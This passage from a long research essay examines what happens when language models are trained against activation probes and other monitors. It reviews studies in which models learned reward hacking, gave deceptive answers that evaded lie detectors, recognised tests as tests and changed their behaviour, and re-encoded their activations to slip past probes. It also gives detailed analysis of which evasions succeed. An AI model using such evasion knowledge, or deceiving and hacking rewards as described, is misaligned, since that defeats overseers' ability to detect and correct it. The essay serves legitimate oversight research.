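| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promises at about its usual rate when the documents implied that the grader wanted the task completed. Most of the difference came from its greater honesty when they implied the opposite. So the late model could behave very well, but whether it did depended on what the documents implied would be rewarded.

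The researchers also averaged results over 14 coding evaluations that used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

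Some transcripts come closer to concealment from an unfamiliar monitor. One model treated the researchers' test as a test and reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. Both models adjusted to a check because they recognised it as one, as a model with a general strategy would. Højmark and colleagues say they picked these transcripts by hand, so the transcripts show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

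None of this training used a probe, and the study did not test whether reward-seeking models evade one. Other findings it reviews suggest that the strategy can leave traces in the activations. Anthropic's activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Linear probes on Claude Fable 5 showed that it represented more and less hackable environments differently. A developer might therefore detect a context-dependent strategy by probing for the belief that triggers it rather than the misbehaviour it covers up. It is uncertain whether that would still work after training against another probe.

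The rise in reward-seeking is not universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The two studies used different models and training runs, so the comparison doesn't show what made o3 more sensitive to its grader.

### When training produces broad traits

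The strong claim is true only if narrow training, such as training against a single probe, at least sometimes produces broad traits, such as general concealment.

Models sometimes learn a general behaviour from narrow training. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice often starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues also trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it fitted the training data better for a change of a given size. It was also more stable, meaning that its fit suffered less when they disturbed it. Their later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow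 Misalignment is Hard* (2026), adds that the general solution has more influence on how the model handles ordinary pretraining text, as though the model already had a concept of being harmful.

A model trained on a lot of text about lying and secrecy may already have a concept of concealment too, and later training might strengthen it for the same reasons. But the preference for general solutions may not carry over to probes. Giving bad advice only about medicine is complicated to learn, since the model has to behave badly on one subject and normally on all others. Evading one linear probe may take only a small shift along one direction, so the narrow solution may be very easy to learn.

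How common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning starts also affects whether it spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict this. In the training method it describes, a model writes several answers to each problem, and training strengthens each answer in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the answers and has a mean advantage Ā, each batch adds

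Δθ = κη·π·Ā

to the behaviour's log-weight, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.10 units per batch. One that appears in 1% of answers gains only 0.02, even with an advantage of 2. The report's developers found that they could predict how behaviours would change more accurately from frequency and reward together than from frequency alone. A highly effective way of hiding could therefore stay rare for a long time if the model hardly ever tries it.

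Varied training can strengthen a general strategy even when each environment comes up rarely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Training strengthens these strategies in every environment where they work, but it strengthens a trick specific to one environment only when that environment comes up.

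*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it wins, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The formula from the Beam report gives a simple version of this. Suppose a training run has N environments in equal shares. A separate trick for each one appears in a fraction p of the answers there, a general strategy appears in a fraction q of answers everywhere, and both earn the same advantage. Averaged over the run, each trick gains in proportion to p/N and the general strategy in proportion to q. The general strategy gains faster at the start when

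N > p/q

If tricks appear in 1% of answers and the general strategy in 0.01%, this takes more than 100 environments. If the general strategy is ten times rarer, it takes more than 1,000.

### What this could mean for an ensemble of probes

These results concern varied tasks, and varied monitors may work differently, so applying them to probe ensembles is an inference. But the arithmetic carries over fairly directly. Suppose a developer trains against k probes and each flag carries a penalty of 1/k of a point. Evading one probe avoids 1/k of a point, while concealing from all of them avoids a whole point. If evasions of a particular probe appear in 1% of programs and general concealment in 0.01%, general concealment gains faster once there are more than 100 probes. If a single flag from any probe triggers the whole penalty, evading one probe may not reduce the penalty, and general concealment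 has an advantage even with a few probes.

On this reasoning, a larger ensemble could push a model towards the kind of concealment that a held-out probe is least able to catch. The geometric argument about ensembles leads to a similar conclusion, but only for evasions that act on what the probes have in common. General concealment need not depend on what the probes share, so a held-out monitor of a different type might also fail to catch it.

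But honesty also works against every probe at once, and it usually starts out far more common than general concealment. Suppose one program in ten is honest and passes its tests, while one in 10,000 uses concealment and earns the same reward. Honest success then increases a thousand times faster at the start. A variety of probes favours general solutions, whether honest or not, over narrow ones. General concealment has an advantage mainly when honest success is rare or impossible, such as when the coding model faces problems it cannot solve.

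The calculation assumes that the model sometimes conceals in general before training begins, because reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. If q is zero, no amount of variety will make general concealment more likely. Nobody knows what q is for the activations of a current model.

### Evidence that training often stays narrow

Much alignment training changes less than its designers hoped. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases resembling those in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026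 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

How broadly training generalizes also varies from model to model. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment benchmarks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 training steps. The improvement extended to subjects absent from training and held up better when prompts tried to give the model a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

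If concealment generalises like this, a held-out probe should work well. Kutasov and colleagues' audits worked much as a held-out monitor should. Training on cases like the test improved the test score, and the audits showed that little else had changed. A model trained against one probe might likewise learn to evade only that probe.

One reason to be careful with this evidence is that a reward-seeking model would also produce narrow results. Højmark and colleagues point out that training may only update a model's beliefs about what is rewarded in a specific setting, without changing what it is trying to do. The model would then behave well in that setting and as before elsewhere. They cite earlier work, led by Schoen, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. If an audit finds no improvement outside the training cases, the model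 may have learned something narrow, or it may have a broad strategy of doing whatever each grader rewards and not have recognised the audit as coming from a grader.

The other reason is that alignment and concealment may not generalise alike. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky expects training against dangerous behaviour in a toy setting to produce only local patches that break later, because nothing in the world corrects an AI whose goals are wrong outside its training cases. Mistaken beliefs do get corrected, because they lead to failed predictions, so he expects capabilities to generalise further than alignment. Skilful concealment depends on understanding who is watching and what they can see, so it looks more like a capability than like alignment. The failures that Lindsey describes fit the prediction about alignment, but they would count against general concealment only if concealment were as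 tied to its training context as alignment is.

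## How to tell general concealment from other reasons a held-out probe fails

Suppose a developer trains a coding model against one probe, and afterwards a held-out probe no longer detects the model's cheating. The model may have learned to conceal in general, but there are at least four other explanations: both probes may rely on the same features, the model's representations may have drifted, its programs may look different, or it may no longer treat cheating as wrong. The remedy depends on the cause, since a new probe fixes a failure caused by drift, for example, but may do little against a model that conceals.

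### Evaded and degraded monitors

Evasion means lower scores for bad cases, and degradation means worse separation of bad cases from good ones. Neither term implies anything about why the scores changed.

Suppose cheating programs scored 0.9 on average before training and honest ones 0.1, and the developer flags anything above 0.5. If training halves every score, the result is evasion without degradation. The averages fall to 0.45 and 0.05, so the old threshold misses most of the cheating, but a new threshold of 0.25 separates the two groups as well as 0.5 did before. If cheating programs still score 0.9 but honest ones rise to 0.7, the result is degradation without evasion. The old threshold flags all the cheating programs but also nearly all the honest ones, and no new threshold separates the groups well.

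Researchers measure this separation with d' ("d prime"), the difference between the groups' mean scores in units of standard deviation:

d' = (μ_bad − μ_good) / σ

It has a simple link to AUC if both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between a random bad score and a random good one is then also normal, with mean μ_bad − μ_good and standard deviation σ√2. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

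AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For d' = 2, this gives Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The table applies both formulas to the example.

| Situation | Mean, cheating | Mean, honest | σ | d' | AUC | Cheating caught at 0.5 | Honest flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 1.00 | over 99% | under 1% |
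| Evaded only | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8 | 1.00 | 16% | under 1% |
| Degraded only | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.92 | over 99% | 98% |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.92 | 2% | under 1% |

The measure comes from signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models. The theory distinguishes an observer's sensitivity, which d' measures, from its criterion, the point at which it answers "yes". Evasion has the same effect as a badly placed criterion. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) notes that when the two groups have different spreads, a version of d' that averages their variances keeps the same relation to AUC. The formula is less reliable for scores that are far from normally distributed, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10 that language-model monitors often return.

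*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives another real example of evasion without degradation, in a Llama model trained against a frozen harmfulness probe. The probe's scores on harmful and harmless answers fell together, so the two groups stayed separable. A new linear probe reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training.

### Five causes of failure

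Two probes can fail together because they read overlapping features. Suppose the cheating programs in the labelled data usually mention the test file, and both probes give weight to an activation that is high whenever the model processes such a mention. If training lowers that activation, both probes miss the cheating. A probe that responds to something else, such as how little a program does with its input, still detects it. A low cosine between the two probes' weights doesn't rule out this overlap.

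Representation drift can break a probe that nobody trained against. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes for four properties to two language models, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine updates that did not use the probes' scores. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, and in at most 3.3% of cases after storing the weights at lower precision. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly survived in a different form. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of 8 to 10 AUC points in one model after fine-tuning on refusals.

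A held-out probe may also give low scores because the model now writes different text. After training against harmfulness probes that the researchers kept updating, the Llama model in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A low harmfulness score is correct for this answer. But different text can also contain another form of the same misbehaviour. For example, if a coding model stops writing the expected answers into its programs and instead replaces the function that runs the tests, a probe fitted only to hardcoded answers may miss it.

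A deception probe has little to detect if the model no longer represents cheating as wrong. Suppose training rewards the coding model thousands of times for hardcoding answers, until it treats a hardcoded answer as a normal way to finish a task. It may then describe openly what it did. Training can change a model's attitudes. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a Llama model gave significantly more positive answers to direct questions about reward hacking after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such documents can change a model's beliefs even when each one opens with a warning that it is false, though the warnings weakened belief in egregious falsehoods. A stated opinion may not match what a deception probe reads, so these results are only indirect evidence that a probe would fail.

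A coding model that had learned general concealment would still hardcode answers and still represent this as something its developer would object to. But it would keep the evidence out of its activations, its chain of thought and its code comments, including on tasks where it had never been penalized.

A held-out probe can fail for several reasons at once. In the earlier example of a model that lowers its scores by writing longer programs, the probe fails both because features overlap and because the text has changed.

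### What each check can show

The checks below assume that the developer can tell which programs cheat. "Works" means that the monitor still detects the cheating or, in the row on the unrelated concept, that concept. The entries are typical results, not certainties.

| Check | Overlapping features | Drift | Different text | No longer seen as wrong | General concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
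| Held-out probe in a control run without the probe penalty | Works | Fails | Usually works | Often fails | Works |
| Retrained probe | Works | Works | Works if its examples include the new text | Works for cheating, fails for deception | May fail |
| Held-out probe on the same text, read through the original model | Either | Works | Fails | Works | Works if only the activations hide the cheating |
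| Frozen probe for an unrelated concept | Works | May fail | Works | Works | Works |
| Monitor of another type, such as one that reads the chain of thought | Works | Works | Either | Works if it looks for the act itself | Fails |
| Held-out probe on an unseen task | Either | Often fails | Usually works | Often fails | Fails |

A control run uses the same tasks and rewards but leaves out the probe penalty, so it shows how much of the failure would have happened anyway. Suppose the held-out probe's d' is 3 before training, 2 after the control run and 1 after training with the penalty. Half of the loss then occurs without the penalty. The two halves look unequal in AUC, which falls from 0.98 to 0.92 and then to 0.76, because AUC changes little while the groups are far apart. Without a control, it is easy to blame the probe penalty for a loss that has another cause. In one of their comparisons,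 Wehner and Fritz found that held-out probes lost more accuracy when a text classifier guided the training than when a probe did.

Removing the penalty also changes how the model behaves, which complicates the comparison. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model could solve number puzzles honestly or peek at a prohibited file. Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A developer cannot compute an AUC on such a model's own outputs, because there are no honest outputs to compare with the dishonest ones.

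A control with a penalty that the model can't evade would be closer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) simulated monitors that can't be evaded by flipping the correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern to exploit. They were studying how much a monitor's accuracy matters, but the same method could match the size of the penalty in a control run. *Honesty Is a Race* uses a similar control, which rewards answers at random with the same average reward at the start.

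**The same text through both models.** A probe's score depends on the text and on the model that reads it, and a developer can vary one at a time. Suppose the held-out probe gives these average scores:

| Text | Read by the original model | Read by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs from before training | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Cheating programs from after training | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Of the total fall of 0.45, changed text accounts for 0.30 and changed activations for 0.15. The text accounts for part of the fall because the probe scores the new programs lower even on the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues used the bottom row to separate what they call semantic evasion, which exploits errors the probe already had, from representation evasion, which changes the activations. In their runs against a probe, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion appeared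 only once reward hacking was common. A developer who ran this check only on the final model would miss that order.

For the top row, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* instead held the text fixed by running the original model's outputs through later versions of the model, saved every ten updates. The original probe became less reliable on some of these versions, while a refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 on all of them.

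Evasion and drift both change the activations, so neither row alone can distinguish them, but comparing the rows may help. Drift should affect old and new programs about equally, as in the example. If the score instead fell by 0.05 on old programs and by 0.40 on new ones, the change would be specific to what the trained model now writes, which is harder to explain as drift.

If a retrained probe works, that suggests drift, overlapping features or a fairly shallow evasion. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes two ways training can break probes without any pressure to hide. In representation collapse, the information itself is gone, so newly fitted probes lose accuracy too. In drift, old probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps, but realigning the activations restored them.

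A developer can realign a probe without labels by running the same texts through the original and updated models, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan tried this in 111 cases where an update had damaged a probe, and it repaired the probe in every case. A map fitted to ordinary text should undo drift and any shift that affects all text equally. It should not undo a change that appears only when the model cheats, so a probe failure that persists after realignment is somewhat better evidence of concealment than a failure before it. Nobody appears to have tested realignment for this purpose.

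How well a refitted probe works also depends on what it is trained to detect. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in which a refitted probe for the task's own domain still separated hacked code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. This result would be expected if the model no longer represented its hacks as deceptive, but a model that had learned to hide deceptive intent could also produce it.

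A frozen probe for an unrelated concept, such as whether a program sorts a list, can help distinguish concealment from drift. A model would not need to disturb this probe to conceal its cheating, but drift might disturb it. A single unrelated probe is a weak check because drift affects some probes more than others. Across all of Duan's updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 of AUC, against 8% of probes for refusal. If the sorting probe is robust, it will keep working through drift that has ruined the deception probe. Several unrelated probes give a fairer comparison, ideally ones that were about as fragile as the deception probe in the control run.

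### What only general concealment predicts

General concealment predicts a combination of results that none of the other four causes should produce alone. The model misbehaves on a task outside the penalised training. Monitors of several types all miss the misbehaviour, although they catch the same misbehaviour in the control run. Probes for unrelated concepts still work on the same outputs, and the model still represents the act as something to hide. The last result is the hardest to establish, because the developer would normally check for it with a deception probe, which the model has learned to evade.

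If the model conceals strategically, its scores on the held-out probe should rise again when it believes that nobody is monitoring it. Drift and overlapping features can't explain such a rise, because they don't depend on what the model believes. A habit of concealment wouldn't produce it either, and a strategic model might not believe what the developer tells it about monitoring.

Each result on its own could have a cause other than general concealment. A probe may fail on an unseen task because of drift, and a retrained probe may fail because the information has collapsed or because it had too few examples. Monitors of different types can share a weakness, especially if they all read the same text. Wong and colleagues found that judges absent from training lost accuracy along with the judge the model was trained against, and they suggest that the judges or their prompts may have been too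 weak. They did not test whether the evasion carried over to an unseen task.

Ordinary causes can also combine to look like concealment. Drift could break every frozen probe on every task while a more persuasive writing style misleads the monitors that read text. The control run would reveal any drift that occurs without a penalty, but a penalty may cause extra drift by changing the weights further. Running the new text through the original model would reveal the change in style, but a model that conceals in general might well change its style too.

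## Whether it matters that the training signal passes through the probe

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes between putting a probe's score in the loss, which gives the model "strong gradient signals on how to break it", and using the score as a reward, which passes no gradient through the probe. Nanda finds the reward less concerning, but he doesn't know how much harder the probe is to break this way. If training with the reward leaves the model's representations mostly unchanged, a held-out probe should still work after the model is trained against another probe, unless the model starts to write text that misleads both.

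### The two gradients

Let θ be the model's weights, x a text, h the activations the model computes on x, and p(h) the probe's output. If the loss contains the term λ·p(h), the chain rule gives its gradient:

∇θ [λ·p(h)] = λ · (∂p/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The factor ∂p/∂h is the direction in which changing the activations raises p fastest. For a linear probe with a logistic output, it equals p(1 − p)·w. The toy probe with weights (0.8, 0.5, −1) gave a cheating program p = 0.60, so the factor is 0.24·w, or (0.19, 0.12, −0.24). Gradient descent moves the activations the opposite way, lowering the first two and raising the third. The program stays the same, but the model comes to represent the cheat differently.

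With a reward, the developer wants to raise the average of R(x) over the texts the model writes. If π(x) is the probability that the model writes x, the standard policy gradient is

∇θ E[R] = E[R(x) · ∇θ log π(x)]

Here R(x) is only a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. Texts with high rewards become more likely and texts with low rewards less likely, but the formula has no term that pushes the model to process a given text differently.

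The formula is exact only if R doesn't depend on θ. When the probe reads the activations of the model in training, R does depend on θ, and the product rule adds a second term:

∇θ E[R] = E[R · ∇θ log π] + E[∇θ R]

The second term is the training signal that passes through the probe. Ordinary reinforcement learning omits this term, while training on fixed texts with the probe in the loss has only this term. A developer can also make the term exactly zero by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's output.

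| Where the probe sits | Push to re-encode the same text | Can re-encoding lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loss | Direct | Yes |
| In the reward, reading the model in training | Only as a side effect | Yes |
| In the reward, reading a frozen copy | None | No |

The middle row is the uncertain one. The same weights determine which texts the model writes and which activations it computes, so an update that makes low-scoring programs more likely also changes the activations. If some internal state tends to produce low-scoring programs, training may strengthen that state and extend it to programs that used to score high. The algebra doesn't show how large this effect is.

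Some researchers think that training through a probe differs in kind from putting the probe in the reward. A reply to the LessWrong post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* rejects the idea that the reward has the same effect, only more slowly. The reply argues that a reward optimises the model's behaviour and affects its representations only indirectly, so it fails in a different way, with the model changing its behaviour rather than its activations to get past the probe.

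### What a reward reinforces

An essay posted on LessWrong in March 2026 argues that using an accurate probe in the reward should mostly teach good behaviour. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and the probe flags 16 of them as reward hacks. Since the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, and very few went unflagged because something inside the model made the probe fail. If honesty explains 99% of the variation in the probe's score and probe failure explains 1%, and the two are about equally easy to learn, the model should learn honesty much faster. If the probe is in the loss instead, the essay predicts that the model will learn evasion, because a small shift in the activations is enough to make the probe fail.

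This argument counts how many attempts of each type escape the flag, but how fast a type spreads also depends on what it earns. Say the 16 unflagged attempts are 15 honest ones and one missed hack, and each training step multiplies a type's share by exp(0.5 × reward). The missed hack earns 1 because it passes the tests. Honest attempts earn r on average, since some of them fail. The hack then catches up with honesty after

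t = ln 15 / (0.5 × (1 − r)) steps

| Average reward of honest attempts | Steps until hacks equal honest attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 108 |
| 1 | Never |

When the problems are hard, a probe that was right about 15 of the 16 attempts delays evasion by seven steps. When honest attempts always succeed, the ratio stays at 15 to 1 indefinitely. So the argument is sound for tasks the model can do honestly, but weak for the tasks on which models are most likely to cheat.

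The calculation also assumes that the missed hack is repeatable, for example because it uses a style the probe always overlooks. If the probe missed it by chance, training has no pattern to reinforce. Only one of the 17 hacks in the 32 attempts got through, so if flagged hacks earn nothing, the average hack earned 1/17, or about 0.06. That is less than the 0.2 that honesty earns even on the hard problems. Equally accurate probes can therefore favour honesty or hacking, depending on whether their misses are random or systematic.

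The essay concedes that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe. It compares anything weaker to a person whose brain scan is fed to a 99.9% accurate lie predictor, which the person would find very hard to evade. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if the predictor's output decides the punishment, the person doesn't need a plan to evade it, because whichever habits of thought happen to draw a weaker punishment will survive.

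In the comments on Nanda's post, another reader guessed that reinforcement learning is worse than differentiating through the probe. This reader expected a model trained with reinforcement learning to learn fairly quickly to keep its thinking from triggering the probe, in a way that would work on more probes. Differentiating through one probe would most likely just break that probe. If so, it would damage the trained-against probe more than reinforcement learning would, and held-out probes less. There is some logic to this guess, because the gradient through a probe contains that probe's exact weights and so points to a narrow solution. A reward shows only which attempts scored well, so the model may find a broader solution.

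The same reader then objected to the guess because developers have trained against reward models for years without any obvious harm to interpretability. A reward model, which scores answers in ordinary training from human preferences, is a language model with what amounts to a linear probe on its last layer. But that probe normally reads the reward model's own activations, not those of the model being scored. As with the frozen copy, the model in training gains nothing by re-encoding, so experience with reward models is weak evidence about probes that read that model's activations.

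### When an undetected lie pays more than the truth

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a very indirect version of the signal. They built a set of 65,000 prompts, each giving an AI assistant some facts and a question about them, with one truthful answer and one that contradicted the facts. The lie detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, fitted to 5% of the examples and used to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, as if human labellers preferred a pleasing lie unless the detector flagged it and they looked more closely.

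For the reinforcement learning runs, they trained a reward model on these labels and trained Llama against it with GRPO, a method that compares several of Llama's answers to each prompt. No gradient passed through the detector, and the detector read only the original model's activations, so Llama could evade the detector only by changing the text it wrote.

When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies gave deceptive answers 93% of the time, compared with 8% for a model whose detector caught 95%.

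Random misses can't explain this. With a catch rate of c, the average lie in the data earns 2(1 − c) − c, or 2 − 3c. At a catch rate of 57% that is 0.29, well below the 1 point for telling the truth. A kind of lie earns more than the truth only if the detector misses it more than two thirds of the time, and the detector missed 43% of lies overall. So the model must have moved towards the kinds of lie that the detector tended to miss. Cundy and Gleave found the same pattern when they varied the reward model. Training with a reward model that had learned from exact labels, including whether the detector had caught each lie, produced more deception at the same catch rate.

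They compared GRPO with DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers and never samples the model's own attempts. With DPO, deception stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates. The DPO model saw only one pair per prompt, which makes it hard to learn which features of a lie get it past the detector. A GRPO model generates several answers and is trained towards the ones that score well. Neither method used a gradient through the probe, so exploration by itself made a large difference. Wehner and Fritz's two methods, one with a probe in the loss and one with a probe that ranks answers, differ both in whether a gradient passes through the probe and in how much the model can explore.

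The strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model also mattered. GRPO subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting one. In theory, the best model under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(R/β), up to a constant, where R is the answer's reward. Suppose the model starts out telling a certain kind of lie once for every 1,000 truthful answers, and the lie earns 1 point more than the truth. With β = 0.1 the lie ends up 22 times as common as the truth, with β = 0.2 it makes up about 13% of answers, and with β = 0.5 less than 1%. The experiments showed a similar pattern. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, values of β below 0.05 gave about 90% undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. At the lowest values, the answers also collapsed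 into one hedging template.

The model evaded the detector's cutoff more than it weakened the detector's ability to tell lies from honest answers. The model that lied in 93% of its answers kept nearly all of those lies below the cutoff used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower cutoff would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring to check for this kind of adaptation, though they did not fit a second detector. They used GPT-4o, the only monitor outside training, to count the lies. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, but its task was easy because every lie contradicted facts in the prompt.

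### A penalty based on the model's own activations

Wong and colleagues studied the less certain case, in which the probe reads the model being trained. They gave Qwen3-4B programming problems that it solved about 20% of the time. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, but the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. It almost never did this before training, but it learned to in all ten runs without a monitor.

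In a preliminary round of the same work in December 2025, a linear probe fitted to examples of this hack and used as a penalty prevented hacking in all three runs. The March 2026 essay cited that result as evidence for its argument. The full study used ten runs per condition, trained for twice as long, and relied mainly on a probe fitted to deception in unrelated datasets. Most runs with that probe as a penalty still ended in hacking.

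The probe may have been too weak to stop hacking even without evasion. It caught 51% of the hacks in a test set and wrongly flagged about 10% of other programs. At that rate, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.51 × 3, or about 2 points. An honest attempt earns about 1.3 if it succeeds 35% of the time, the solve rate when hacking began to rise sharply. Hacking therefore earned more reward than honest attempts from the start, and evading the probe then increased that reward. This fits the earlier finding that the model shifted its representations only after hacking had become common.

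That shift is the most important result for the theory. After training with the penalty, the model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average than the original model's on the same text, on a scale from 0 to 1. No gradient had passed through the probe, so an ordinary reward penalty was enough to make the model re-encode what it wrote. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a follow-up by Cundy, Gleave and two colleagues, had found otherwise. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already shown that indirect pressure can be enough with chain-of-thought monitors, where a reward penalty alone produced obfuscated reasoning.

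Routine representation drift is an unlikely explanation for the shift. When the researchers dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, the shift disappeared, although the model still learned to hack by exploiting errors the probe already had. Dropping flagged attempts removes any comparison in which a flagged program scores worse than an unflagged one, so the model gets much less information about the probe. The shift also tended to grow with the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). Large penalties suppressed hacking better, so the developer has to trade the risk of hacking against the risk of a shift. In the most extreme setting, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score and worth up to twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe didn't flag.

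When the researchers repeated three earlier runs with a probe fitted to hacks from those runs, there was no hacking and no shift in the activations. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking well, but the activations shifted by 0.32, as much as with the weaker probe. The preliminary round had not measured such shifts, so one may have gone unnoticed despite that round's success.

In another run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of programs at first, all of them wrongly, because the model never hacked. The penalty pushed the model to reduce these false alarms, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. In tests on hacks written by other models, the share it caught fell from 89% to 48%, even though the model being trained had no hacks to conceal and its programs looked normal. The variance argument doesn't cover this case, because it considers only missed hacks, and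 false alarms also create pressure on the representations.

The same study tests two parts of the calculation about honest and hacked attempts, including the role of random errors. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90% accurate simulated monitor, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. This supports the idea that systematic misses cause most of the harm.

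The other is the difficulty of the problems. When the researchers added easier problems, so that the model initially solved 49% instead of 20%, hacking appeared in 60% of unmonitored runs instead of 100%, and about 70 steps later on average. The calculation predicts the delay. It also predicts, wrongly in this case, that hacking eventually takes over whenever honest solutions earn less than the maximum reward. When the researchers doubled the length of the runs on easy problems, the hacking rates barely changed. The calculation holds the honest reward fixed, whereas a real model gets better at the problems, and it assumes that the model has already found the hack.

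Another result complicates the variance argument. The researchers used perfect labels to drop every hack from training, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Many of the remaining programs had also overwritten the tests, but they did not count as hacks because they either solved the problem anyway or failed even their own version of the tests. Reinforcing the ones that solved the problem made overwriting more common, and full hacks followed.

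The penalised probe read layer 22 of 36. The researchers had also fitted probes to four other layers with the same data, but did not use them to train the model. Scores shifted a lot at layer 22, less at layer 18 and not at all at layer 9, while at layers 27 and 35 they rose slightly. Since later layers compute everything from earlier ones, the later probes must have used information that passed through layer 22 in a form the penalised probe no longer detected. This is good evidence of probe-specific evasion, at least in the activations.

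Monitors that read text did worse. In three runs, the accuracy of the language model used as a judge in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three held-out judges that read the same programs fell by 30% to 34%. Reinforcement learning therefore produced some broader evasion. Evasion through text carried over to other monitors of text, while the shift in activations stayed close to the layer under pressure. Several held-out probes would protect a developer against that shift, but not necessarily against a change in the text that misleads all of them.

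It is less clear how far the practical advice carries over. Wong and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that better monitor designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in two further settings. In the November 2026 version, they claim this only for some designs. In a medical chat setting, dropping flagged answers and using a more sensitive probe reduced flattery of the user to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a setting where the model invented biographical facts, similar changes to the probe reduced the problem by only 9 percentage points.

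### Scoring the text through a frozen copy

In the most successful of these experiments, the reward came from a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to deal with its own factual errors. Two monitoring probes first flagged claims that the model had probably made up. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and wrote a short response. One reward probe scored retractions and another scored corrections, both using the original, frozen Gemma's activations on the response. The reward also depended on whether the frozen model judged the response legible and on topic.

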